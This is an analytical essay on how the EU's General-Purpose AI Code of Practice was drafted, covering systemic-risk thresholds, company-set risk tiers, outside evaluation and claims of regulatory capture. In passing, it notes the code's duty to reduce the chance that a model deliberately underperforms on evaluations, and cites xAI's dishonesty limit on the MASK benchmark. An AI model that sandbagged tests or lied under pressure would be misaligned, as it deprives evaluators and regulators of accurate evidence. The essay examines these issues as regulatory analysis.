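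Critics of the third draft also questioned who would decide which risks were foreseeable. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 asked, "But what is foreseeable?" and expected the answer to be left to providers. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen of their "great concern". The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" comes from the Act, which applies it to a risk's negative effects. The third draft instead used a version of it to determine whether a company had to examine a risk at all. The company would make that judgement itself, and would have to pay for the assessment if it decided one was required.

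An objective standard limits the company's freedom because the AI Office can argue that a careful provider would have foreseen the harm. But the Office needs evidence about the model to argue this, and the company usually has most of it. The final code reduced this problem by making the search for risks unconditional, but the company is still the first to judge whether a risk is specific to frontier capabilities.

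The chairs' reliance on other laws has also become less convincing since March 2025. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment, but legislators have postponed the main obligations. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, names discrimination, but Hacker and colleagues note that its systemic risk duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They do not cover models outside those services. It also makes little sense to rely on each seller to discover a bias separately if hundreds of products inherit it from one model.

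On balance, the definition supports the chairs' refusal to presume that every advanced model creates a systemic risk of discrimination, but it doesn't support assuming that none does. The third draft's explanation also included no evidence for treating manipulation differently, even though older models can assist with that too. Because the empirical question is still open, a case-by-case search is defensible, provided that somebody outside the company checks the result.

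### Which models the duties cover

High-impact capabilities also determine which models fall under the duties. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has them. The Commission can also designate a model as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. To make the first route workable, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

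A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^25 FLOP.

That threshold is fixed, while the most advanced models keep improving. If the leading developers train with 10^27 FLOP, the Act will still presume that a model at the threshold, trained with 1% of that computation, matches the best. Hacker and colleagues warn that the threshold may also miss smaller but dangerous systems embedded in critical infrastructure while covering large models that few people use.

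They also argue that the duties should apply only to models that pose an actual systemic risk. On this view, a model with advanced capabilities but near-perfect safeguards could be exempt. This fits the purpose of the rules but would be difficult to apply, because a regulator can hardly know how good the safeguards are before the provider has done the testing that the rules require.

The chairs wrote all three drafts on the assumption that few models and few providers would be covered. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they suggested that if the numbers grew, they might need more detailed tiers so that the heaviest duties would fall on the riskiest models. In the third draft, from the European Commission, they wrote that the assumption "seems to be confirmed" by information from the AI Office. The recitals of the final safety chapter do not mention this assumption.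 The chairs instead put their figure of 5 to 15 providers in the separate closing statement, along with their warning that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold. That statement does not bind signatories or the Commission.

The chairs reasoned as they had in the dispute over discrimination. They argued that the core of the definition is that the risk is specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models, and in July 2025 they named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models under these duties. A fixed compute threshold fits poorly with that reading because it can cover a company whose model is ordinary for its year. That company would then have to assess four compulsory risks that the chairs had selected with the most advanced models in mind.

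The final code lets a signatory do less work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that either reached the market before the code's publication or has been through the full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must not create materially different ways for the harm to occur. Samwald and colleagues also require the signatory to know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards. They assume a signatory has this knowledge only of its own models and of models for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A newcomer may therefore struggle to use a rival's closed model as its reference, even if its own model is plainly weaker. This provision is most useful to established developers releasing variants of their own models.

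A lasting solution has to come from the European Commission. The chairs suggested raising the threshold, making the presumption easier to contest, and looking at thresholds based on something other than computation, such as capabilities. The Commission has issued its guidelines on counting computation, and its page about the final code still refers to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models" without giving a figure. In the version of their paper for a June 2026 conference, Hacker and colleagues gave 10^25 FLOP as the current threshold and described it as "already under scrutiny for revision". It is unclear whether the Commission had chosen a different number by December 2026. Unless it has, a provider that passes 10^25 FLOP starts with the presumption against it, however far its model is behind the leaders.

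## How exact are the code's evaluation thresholds and testing duties?

Before a signatory releases a model with systemic risk, it must decide whether the risks are acceptable. The code describes the steps of that decision at length and puts numbers on some of them, but it sets no test result at which every signatory must hold a model back. Under Measure 4.1, each company defines its own limits, justifies them to the AI Office and must then keep to them.

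### From a scenario to a release decision

The company starts with its list of systemic risks, which always includes the four specified ones. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a criminal group using the model to break into hospitals and lock their records. The third draft, published by the European Commission, required at least one scenario for every risk, with a path from the model to the harm. The final text by Samwald and colleagues requires "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and detail to the company.

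Commitment 3 then calls for five kinds of work on each risk:

1. The company gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks or the abilities of rival models.
2. It runs model evaluations.
3. It models the risk, tracing how an ability shown in a test could lead to real harm.
4. It estimates how probable and how severe the harm is.
5. It monitors the model after release and uses what it learns to correct the earlier steps.

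Appendix 3 governs the second step. Evaluations need "internal validity", meaning the result is accurate within the test. For example, the model must not have seen the test questions during training. They also need "external validity", meaning the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the evaluations. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms, and check whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them.

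Under Commitment 4, the company compares all this evidence with its own limits. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

This last duty became firmer during drafting. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* let a company describe in advance how it might proceed after deciding to stop, including through a cost-benefit analysis. The final text does not include the cost-benefit option, although a company could still try to argue that a large benefit makes a risk "acceptable", a word the code does not define.

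### Each company sets its own tiers

The limits usually take the form of systemic risk tiers. A company must use tiers for the four specified risks, but may choose different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and defined by what the model can do, with at least one above the model's current level. A company may also include the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk in the definitions.

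Reaching a tier does not automatically stop a release. For example, if a model falls in a company's second tier because it can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure, the company may still judge the risk acceptable if its filters reliably block such requests. In its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages risk, the company must say which safeguards each tier calls for and when it expects to reach the next tier. It must also justify how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

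The drafters initially considered more uniform risk tiers. In the first draft, they asked participants what the tiers should be and whether a consensus was forming. In the second, Oliver and colleagues wanted tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, and at least one tier of unacceptable risk for every risk a company identified. The third draft asked providers to define the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, according to a March 2025 summary by Lexis+, a legal information service.

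The final code has no common scale. It also replaces the unacceptable tier with one that the model has only to have not reached. This requirement is easier to satisfy because a company whose model reaches its highest tier can add another above it. The company would have to explain the change in a changelog and show that the risk was still acceptable, but it would not have to name in advance a capability level at which it would stop.

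The code also requires a safety margin that takes account of errors in testing, improvements after release and safeguards that fail. A company that considers a 60% success rate too dangerous shouldn't release a model that scores 59%, because the true figure may be higher. The margin need only be "appropriate". The third draft required a "sufficiently wide" margin and asked companies to express it in numbers where they could. The final text drops the preference for numbers, but companies must give the AI Office details of the margin they used.

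The AI Office sees the tiers shortly before release, but no step in the timetable requires its approval. A company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and give the Office access within five business days of finalising it, which can leave the Office about a week. The Model Report, which contains the test results and the case for release, is not due until release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, most of the report can follow up to 15 business days later.

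### Where the code gives numbers

The table runs roughly from the most exact provisions to the least exact.

| Matter | What the code fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Which circumstances are "exceptional" enough to excuse a delay |
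| Samples of test inputs and outputs | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | How many more the AI Office may request |
| Delay to outside evaluators' publications | 30 business days at most | When a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary" |
| Outside attackers the company must defend against | About ten professionals working for several months with up to €1 million | Which other attackers to plan for |
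| Time for testing | 20 business days, as an example suitable for most cases | How much time a given risk and method need |
| Quality of evaluations | Validity, reproducibility and strong elicitation | What counts as "state of the art" |
| Risk estimates | Probability and severity | Any "adequate" format, including words |
| Safety margin | The kinds of uncertainty to consider | The size |
| Tiers | Measurable, defined by capability, at least one not reached | Where each tier begins |
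| Acceptable risk | Nothing | The whole judgement, subject to justification |

Most of the numbers concern deadlines, paperwork and resources. The figures for the attacker are unusual because they describe a threat, though they cover only the theft of a model, not what criminals might do with it. They were also easier to write, since security specialists already had a scale for attackers, while no comparable scale existed for the danger of a model. In the second draft, Oliver and colleagues simply referred to a level on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation.

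The code's vague terms are more specific than they seem, because the glossary defines them. "Best practice" means the method that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best available. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, and "goes beyond best practice". So a company can't defend a weak test by saying that all its competitors use it. The second draft's definition for evaluations was easier to check, since a method counted as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best. The final wording is vaguer but probably more demanding, because the forefront of a field can be well ahead of what most of its members accept.

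The term "appropriate" is less useful to the regulator. The glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so someone must still decide what is necessary.

### The performance indicators

The chairs originally planned for much more precision. In the first draft, they described three levels of detail, with key performance indicators at the lowest level. They also suggested "if-then" rules. If tests showed that a model had capability X, the company would have to put safeguards Y in place, guided by indicators Z. The draft did not specify X, Y or Z.

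The code's second draft supplied many indicators, which Oliver and colleagues called preliminary. For the highest risk tier, 80% of evaluations were to be state of the art, and half of them were to have been reproduced by independent teams or in later runs. Engineers were to spend 75% as many hours drawing out a model's abilities as they spent on the company's largest internal non-safety project. Larger companies were to devote 10% of all research hours to exploratory safety research.

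None of these targets would have stopped a dangerous model. They measured how much testing a company did, how well it tested or whether it had written something down. A company could have met every target and still chosen its own limit for cyberattacks. The second draft included these indicators, but Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, still criticised its ambiguous language and unclear deployment decisions while calling it a significant improvement.

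The chairs removed the indicators from the third draft and told participants not to expect them in the final code. Their usual reason was that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", which means meeting a target without achieving its purpose. For example, a company that runs ten evaluations, six of them state of the art, scores 60% and misses the 80% target. If it drops three of the weaker tests, it scores six out of seven, or 86%, and passes even though it tests less.

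That is a good reason to drop the 80% target. The chairs also had a good reason to drop the target on engineering hours, which they thought didn't suit the size and structure of many providers. The case for dropping the 10% share of research time is weaker. Companies could have relabelled ordinary research as safety research, but an auditor might have caught some of that, and the target would have forced large companies to spend significant money. The third draft kept a duty to do exploratory work, and the final code requires "open-ended testing", but neither specifies an amount.

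The code kept a form of the if-then rule. Every framework must state which safeguards the company will need when a model reaches each tier. But the company now defines both the tiers and the safeguards.

### Independent external evaluators

The direction of change is less obvious for the duty to bring in outside evaluators. Under the first draft, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", but the measure containing this duty applied only "as appropriate". The chairs were also still asking when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive.

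Oliver and colleagues report that some participants wanted stricter requirements and others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few mature evaluators and feared that the measure could become a system of prior approval. Other stakeholders insisted on mandatory testing.

The chairs' compromise in the second draft applied the duty only when a provider lacked in-house expertise or could not show, for a given risk, that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market. A provider that looked for a qualified evaluator in good faith and found none could rely on its own tests and explain why in its report.

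The argument over mandatory external assessment continued after the third draft. The think tank interface (2025) called such assessment "fiercely contested" and argued that stringent third-party checks were vital to the integrity of the safety process.

In the final code, outside evaluation is the default for every systemic risk the company identifies. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.
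- The company fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identifies.

A company that uses the second exception has to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second draft only required the company to justify the absence. The final version is somewhat stricter, since a company without outside evidence should need a wider safety margin, but the code doesn't specify how much wider.

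The first exception is also narrower in one respect than the second draft's version, which let a company point to any sufficiently similar model on the market. A company must now know more about the reference model than it usually can about a competitor's. However, a company that lacks the expertise to test a risk itself no longer needs outside help if its model meets the conditions for similarity.

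The evaluators have no veto, but the company must describe whether and how their findings influenced its decision, and include their available reports in the Model Report, subject to confidentiality. The company also judges whether a candidate evaluator is "adequately qualified", so it could search half-heartedly and then reject everyone. A regulator could reasonably ask to see the call for evaluators, the applications and the reasons for refusal.

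If a company kept a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days and then gave the chosen evaluator another 20 for testing, the process would take eight weeks, not counting negotiations. This helps explain why providers found the duty burdensome, and is a good reason to begin the search while the model is still in training.

The rules for outside researchers' work after a model's release improved more clearly. An indicator in the second draft would have let researchers publish their findings after 60 days. The final code shortens this to 30 business days, or about 42 calendar days, and puts the limit in a measure instead of an indicator, which seemed optional. Companies must also offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

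### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

If a model qualifies for the exception for similar models on a given risk, it needs no outside evaluation of that risk before release, and the company need not offer researchers the access just described. The company also need not publish a summary of its Model Report for a qualifying model. If the model qualifies for all its risks, the company can also skip the report updates that the code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models.

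Some exception like this makes sense because a company may release a smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already tested for months. Repeating every test would take evaluators away from newer models, where they are needed more. But a loose definition of similarity could let untested models through.

The chairs recognised this danger in March 2025. Their third draft let companies reuse earlier analysis only for "safely derived models". Developers had to make these directly from a model that had gone through the code's own risk process, for example by compressing that model or training it a little further. The chairs warned that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

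The final definition is broader. The new model need not derive from the reference model, and a reference model older than the code need not have gone through the code's process. The company must have no reasonable grounds to believe the older model's risks are unacceptable, a much weaker requirement than a full assessment. The chairs had asked for feedback on this point, but the public never had a chance to comment on the wording they adopted.

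This weakening should matter less with time, because a model that scores no higher than one from mid-2025 is now well behind the most advanced models. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

A longer-lasting problem is that the code disregards "minor increases" in capability that do not materially increase the risk. It is unclear whether a model that qualified for this exception can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, ten successive increases of 2% would compound to about 22%, even though each looked minor. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last fully tested one.

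### Dilution or immature measurement?

The drafters had strong reasons not to write a universal test score into the code. In the third draft they called the state of the art in systemic risk assessment "under-developed". Nobody could say with confidence what a 40% success rate on simulated company networks meant for a real hospital. Developers improve models and tests quickly, so a score chosen in 2025 might have been irrelevant within a year. Worse, a company whose model scored just below the limit could have claimed that the model was safe according to the code.

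None of these problems applies to counting days or samples, which goes a long way towards explaining why the numbers appear where they do.

Immature measurement is a reason to be careful about tests, but it doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable. The chairs could have set a risk threshold and let companies choose how to show that they were below it. Risk is difficult to estimate, and thirteen appointed experts had no obvious mandate to decide how much danger the European public should bear. Yet a company has even less claim to decide this, particularly about its own product.

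Removing the common scale is harder to justify. The scale would have let the AI Office compare companies without fixing any limit, and the chairs had already allowed for immature science by requiring it only "where possible" in the second draft. Removing it therefore diluted the code, as did replacing the unacceptable tier. The code was also diluted after the last public comment round, when it lost the request to express safety margins in numbers and the third draft's duty to use best efforts to state estimates of the main risks as quantitative indicators.

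Between the second draft and the final code, the passages on tiers became weaker, but the provisions on outside evaluation and the duty not to proceed became stronger. Reading only the passages on tiers, or only Appendix 3, could therefore give a misleading impression of how the text changed overall.

### Two companies with the same test result

Suppose two invented providers, Halden and Tarn, each test a new model on 50 simulated company networks. Each model breaks into 20 of them (40%) without human help.

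In the tier of Halden's framework that begins at 30%, Halden considers the risk acceptable only with a system for detecting criminal users, which it hasn't finished building. The next tier begins at 70%. Halden has to hold the model back because, it argues, criminals can attack thousands of companies at once, so even a modest success rate would do great damage.

Tarn begins its first serious tier at 60% and subtracts a ten-point safety margin, so it would stop at 50%. It argues that the simulated networks have no security staff and that real attacks would fail far more often, and it releases the model.

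Both sets of tiers are measurable, concern capability and include a level that the model has not reached. The AI Office therefore could not object just because Tarn's limit is twice Halden's, though it would have better grounds for several other objections.

It could start with the test. If Tarn gave the model one hour per network while the criminals in its scenario would have weeks, the test did not match the attackers' ability to draw out what the model can do. A score of 54% on a longer test would put Tarn over its own stopping point.

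The safety margin might also be too small. The code requires companies to consider the accuracy of similar past assessments and improvements after release. If Tarn's previous model gained 22 points in the six months after release because users built better tools for it, a ten-point margin is hard to defend. A 22-point margin would lower the stopping point to 38%, and the new model would fail even with its original score.

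The Office could also ask for evidence that security staff make such a difference. Tarn has to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and a bare assertion about real networks does little to justify them. But if Tarn produced good field data, the Office would find it hard to reject the tier as inappropriate.

Halden's stricter limit would help the regulator somewhat, because signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework and a rival's framework is evidence of what is possible. But one cautious company doesn't establish the state of the art. If several companies and independent researchers supported a limit near 30%, Tarn would need a much better explanation for its looser one.

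The result also gives companies an incentive to set high thresholds, because Halden is bound by the number it wrote down, while Tarn keeps its freedom by choosing a higher one. Halden could raise its own tier to 50%, record the reason in its changelog and release the model after a new assessment. The AI Office could challenge a reason that Halden gave only after a disappointing test, but it would have to argue from the evidence, since the code does not forbid the change.

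### The tiers that companies have published

Outsiders can only partly compare the tiers companies actually set. The AI Office receives the full framework, but the public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) published a template for these documents, drawn mainly from the code, with example language and placeholders.

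Several signatories published their own safety frameworks in 2025, and their treatment of cyber offence varied widely. OpenAI's April *Preparedness Framework* had a "High" level for a model that removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. One way to reach it was to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The September version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* instead based its level on whether a model gave attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The first definition concerns what the model can do, while the second depends more on a forecast of the consequences, so a model could easily reach one level and not the other.

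The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no formal threshold for cyber operations and listed them as a capability that needed further investigation. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents both predate the final code, so they don't show what either company later gave the AI Office.

xAI was the most numerical. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries before deployment. For loss of control, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure. Anyone with the test can check these limits, which is more than one can say of "severe scale". But the limit on restricted queries measures how often the model refuses, not what it is able to do, and Measure 4.1 requires tiers based on capabilities. As for the limit on dishonesty, a model that lied in 49%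 of the test cases would have met it.

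## Did the regulated companies capture the code?

During drafting, the code lost its common scale for risk tiers, its numerical targets for testing and its compulsory entry on discrimination. The companies that would have to follow the code had reason to welcome each change, so it is worth investigating whether they captured it.

### What would prove capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard for claims of regulatory capture. It defines captured regulation as "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, The New Rambler's review of the book).

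A chapter of the book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, turns the definition into a test. Anyone who alleges capture has to do three things:

1. State what the public interest required, precisely enough that somebody could argue against it.
2. Show that the rule moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the move and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused much of it.

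Most accusations of capture fall short of this standard. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railroads' view as it grew older. The letter proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission.

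A match between a rule and an industry's wishes is weak evidence that the industry captured the rule. Suppose a company asks for forty changes to a draft, and the drafters adopt ten of them for reasons of their own. An account that lists only those ten will make the company look more influential than it was. Judging its influence also requires knowing which thirty requests the drafters refused and why they adopted the other ten.

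The words "consistently or repeatedly" make the test harder still for a document drafted only once. The sensible way to apply them is to judge each provision separately, then look for a pattern. Moss and Carpenter support this approach in the book's conclusion, where they describe capture as "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional".

### The Google and Microsoft papers

The main evidence comes from an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published on 30 April 2025. The two groups interviewed insiders and obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states. Both companies argued in these papers that the code's requirements went beyond the AI Act and would hold back innovation. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in its own paper.

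Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become an optional risk. The campaigners conclude that the two rivals coordinated their positions on small details of the code. That is the most likely explanation, although the text may have come from a trade association they both belong to. Either way, the companies clearly wanted this change and acted to get it, which satisfies much of the third part of the test.

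The papers also suggest that the pressure might have worked through governments. The companies sent the papers to governments, whose representatives sit on the AI Board, and the Board had a say in whether the code was adequate. But it is unclear whether any government passed the argument on, or whether the chairs would have kept discrimination on the list without that pressure.

The rest of the test is harder to satisfy. The chairs removed discrimination from the risks every provider must assess, on the ground that the Act covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. That reading is open to dispute, but it is a serious one that someone with no stake in the outcome could reach. If it is correct, the chairs had no power to make every provider assess the risk, even if that would have been desirable.

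### Copyright and the softer verbs

The campaigners also compared the wording of the second and third drafts, and their clearest examples come from the copyright chapter. A person at a non-profit told them that industry resisted this chapter far more strongly than outside evaluation or risk mitigation. In a document for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

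Early drafts required "copyright due diligence", meaning that a company would check the legal status of a third-party dataset before training on it. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. The third draft required the company only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the dataset. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright also became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

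The comparison stops at the third draft, from March, and the final copyright chapter changed in both directions. It is more favourable to the companies on third-party datasets, because it no longer has a separate measure on them. But the companies did not keep all their gains on output. Signatories must put in place appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent the model from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, which is firmer than the March wording, "reasonable efforts to mitigate". They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms.

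The test is hard to apply to the dataset measure because it isn't obvious what the public interest requires. Authors and publishers have a financial stake in strict copyright rules and lobbied for them. The public certainly has an interest in enforcing the law, and rightsholders often cannot find out whether a company trained on their work. But a duty to investigate every purchased dataset might also favour the richest developers, who can afford the lawyers. The companies asked for the change and got it, which makes capture plausible. A stronger conclusion would require showing that the original duty was both lawful and worth its cost.

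### The consultants and the complaint to the Ombudsman

The Commission hired three organisations to support the AI Office during the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, all three had ties to model providers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, during the drafting. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, at €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

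Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, was more cautious than they were. He said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and were not illegal, but could be problematic from a political or democratic point of view. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared the ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

In May 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera. The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicts of interest that might harm the work. The Commission denied the campaigners' related claim that technology companies had more access to the drafting than others.

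The outcome of the complaint is unclear. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* does not include it among the key inquiries it describes. In May 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three ongoing inquiries into AI, and none concerned the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. That suggests no inquiry into the complaint was open by then. The office may have rejected the complaint, resolved it or never opened a case.

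The same campaigners, Corporate Europe Observatory, made a separate complaint about standards for AI, which is the subject of *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the Ombudswoman to the Commission's president. The Ombudswoman closed that case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the record accompanying a reply from the European Commission (2026). Her decision does not settle whether the consultants acted improperly.

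The Commission has taken such conflicts seriously before. It ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because people might see the result as biased, according to the European Ombudsman (2023). After an earlier inquiry, the EU also changed its procurement law to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, as the Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration* describes.

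Even a proven breach of procurement rules would not show that the companies captured the code. Insiders said the consultants summarised written comments, organised meetings and handled communications. Of these tasks, summarising is the one that could have mattered, because a consultant could leave out an inconvenient argument, but nobody has produced an example of this. The AI Office could settle the question by publishing the summaries beside the original comments.

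### Access in the last weeks and pressure from Washington

Ten days before the code came out, Nemitz and Oueslati reported that a small group of leading US companies had received exclusive access to its latest version. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a think tank. Both were well placed to hear of such access, but they did not name the companies or their source.

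If the report is right, the process was unfair to the other participants, who had seen nothing since March, and it gave the companies an opportunity to change the text. But not all the changes made after March favored the companies. They gained a looser exception for models similar to existing ones and no longer had to try to express safety margins in numbers. However, the duty to search for further risks became unconditional, and outside evaluation, which providers had resisted since the early drafts, ended up as the default.

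The US government intervened openly. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, Euronews noted in April 2025. In the letter, the mission called the code too burdensome and urged the EU to pause implementation of the AI Act, according to press reports that Corporate Europe Observatory cites. In February, President Trump had threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies, and Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris that regulation could "kill" AI.

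The letter became public about seven weeks after the third draft, so it is a poor explanation for that draft's changes. The February threats came early enough to have influenced them. The Commission did not grant the pause for general-purpose models, whose rules took effect on schedule in August 2025. The postponement of other parts of the Act came later.

Pressure from a government is also hard to count under a test that requires action by the industry itself. The campaigners say the technology companies "weaponised" Washington, which had its own reasons to oppose European rules. A company's request for the letter would link the industry to the government's pressure, but the investigation does not cite one.

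### What the companies opposed and still got

The companies' account is almost the opposite of the campaigners'. The companies said that other participants outnumbered them and that the chairs were inventing duties the law did not contain. Being outnumbered mattered little because the process had no votes. The legal objection deserves more weight because independent lawyers also made it, citing outside evaluation before release as one example of such a duty.

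The treatment of outside evaluation is also the best evidence against the claim that companies captured the code as a whole. Providers fought mandatory outside evaluation and won exceptions, but the chairs kept it as the default. The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, still complained of a disproportionate burden when the final code appeared.

Other parts of the code go further than the companies' earlier voluntary policies. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, but the code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had no formal threshold for cyber operations, whereas the code requires risk tiers for cyber offence. Companies could also rewrite their voluntary policies without explaining themselves to a regulator, but under the code they must justify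 their frameworks to the AI Office and report serious incidents within fixed deadlines.

The companies' old policies are the wrong baseline for judging capture, because capture means moving a rule away from the public interest. A rule could be stricter than anything a company had promised and still be much weaker than the public needed. Comparing the code with those policies does show that the companies didn't simply get their existing practices copied into it.

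### An exemption without a known sponsor

A gap in the code isn't enough to show that companies captured it, as one disputed provision illustrates. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on their models' energy consumption, including the energy used in development, but the final code appears to exempt them in some circumstances. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act throughout, called this a loophole that violates the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*).

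A member of the Parliament asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the law. The Commission replied that it could judge only whether the code as a whole was adequate. The member then complained to the Ombudswoman, who opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to justify that position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

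The public interest is unusually easy to state here because legislators wrote the requirement into the Act. The exemption also saves companies work, but neither Lagodinsky's criticism nor the Ombudswoman's inquiry identifies a company that asked for it. The chairs may have added it because a developer that rents computers sometimes cannot find out how much electricity those computers used. The exemption may well be unlawful even if it did not result from regulatory capture.

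### The power of not signing

Companies could get a duty weakened by credibly threatening not to sign the code, even if they persuaded no one that the duty was wrong. The strength of that threat depends on how much it would cost to show compliance another way. Suppose following the code would cost a provider €30 million a year and the alternative would cost €40 million. The provider would sign, even if it had threatened not to. If the alternative cost only €20 million, the drafters would have to cut the code's cost by a third or lose the signature.

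The Commission could therefore strengthen its position by demanding more of companies that don't sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati thought its position was already strong, because a company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods work equally well. They added that US courts might treat a refusal to follow the code as negligence, though this is speculative. They mainly objected that some in the EU judged the code's success by whether companies signed it. A civil society representative described the effect to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying that the drafters would not give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

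Civil society groups could also walk out, and Reporters Without Borders did. But threatening to leave gave them much less leverage, because the code would go ahead without them and some of those who stayed feared that leaving would only weaken the text further.

Accounts of Meta's position differ. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, while the campaigners report that its chief lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes. Only a conditional refusal would give drafters a reason to make concessions, because they could still win Meta's signature. A conditional refusal also fits better with Meta's continued lobbying.

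Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling the copyright rules overreach, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included about two dozen other companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither Apple nor any Chinese developer was on it. The Commission updates the list as companies join or leave, and it is unclear how much the list has changed since then.

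The signatures prove little about capture. Google and Microsoft may have signed because the chairs had met enough of their demands, or because staying out would have been more expensive. Google signed while warning that the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Meta's refusal doesn't prove the code was strict either, since a company may refuse for political reasons or because it objects to a single chapter.

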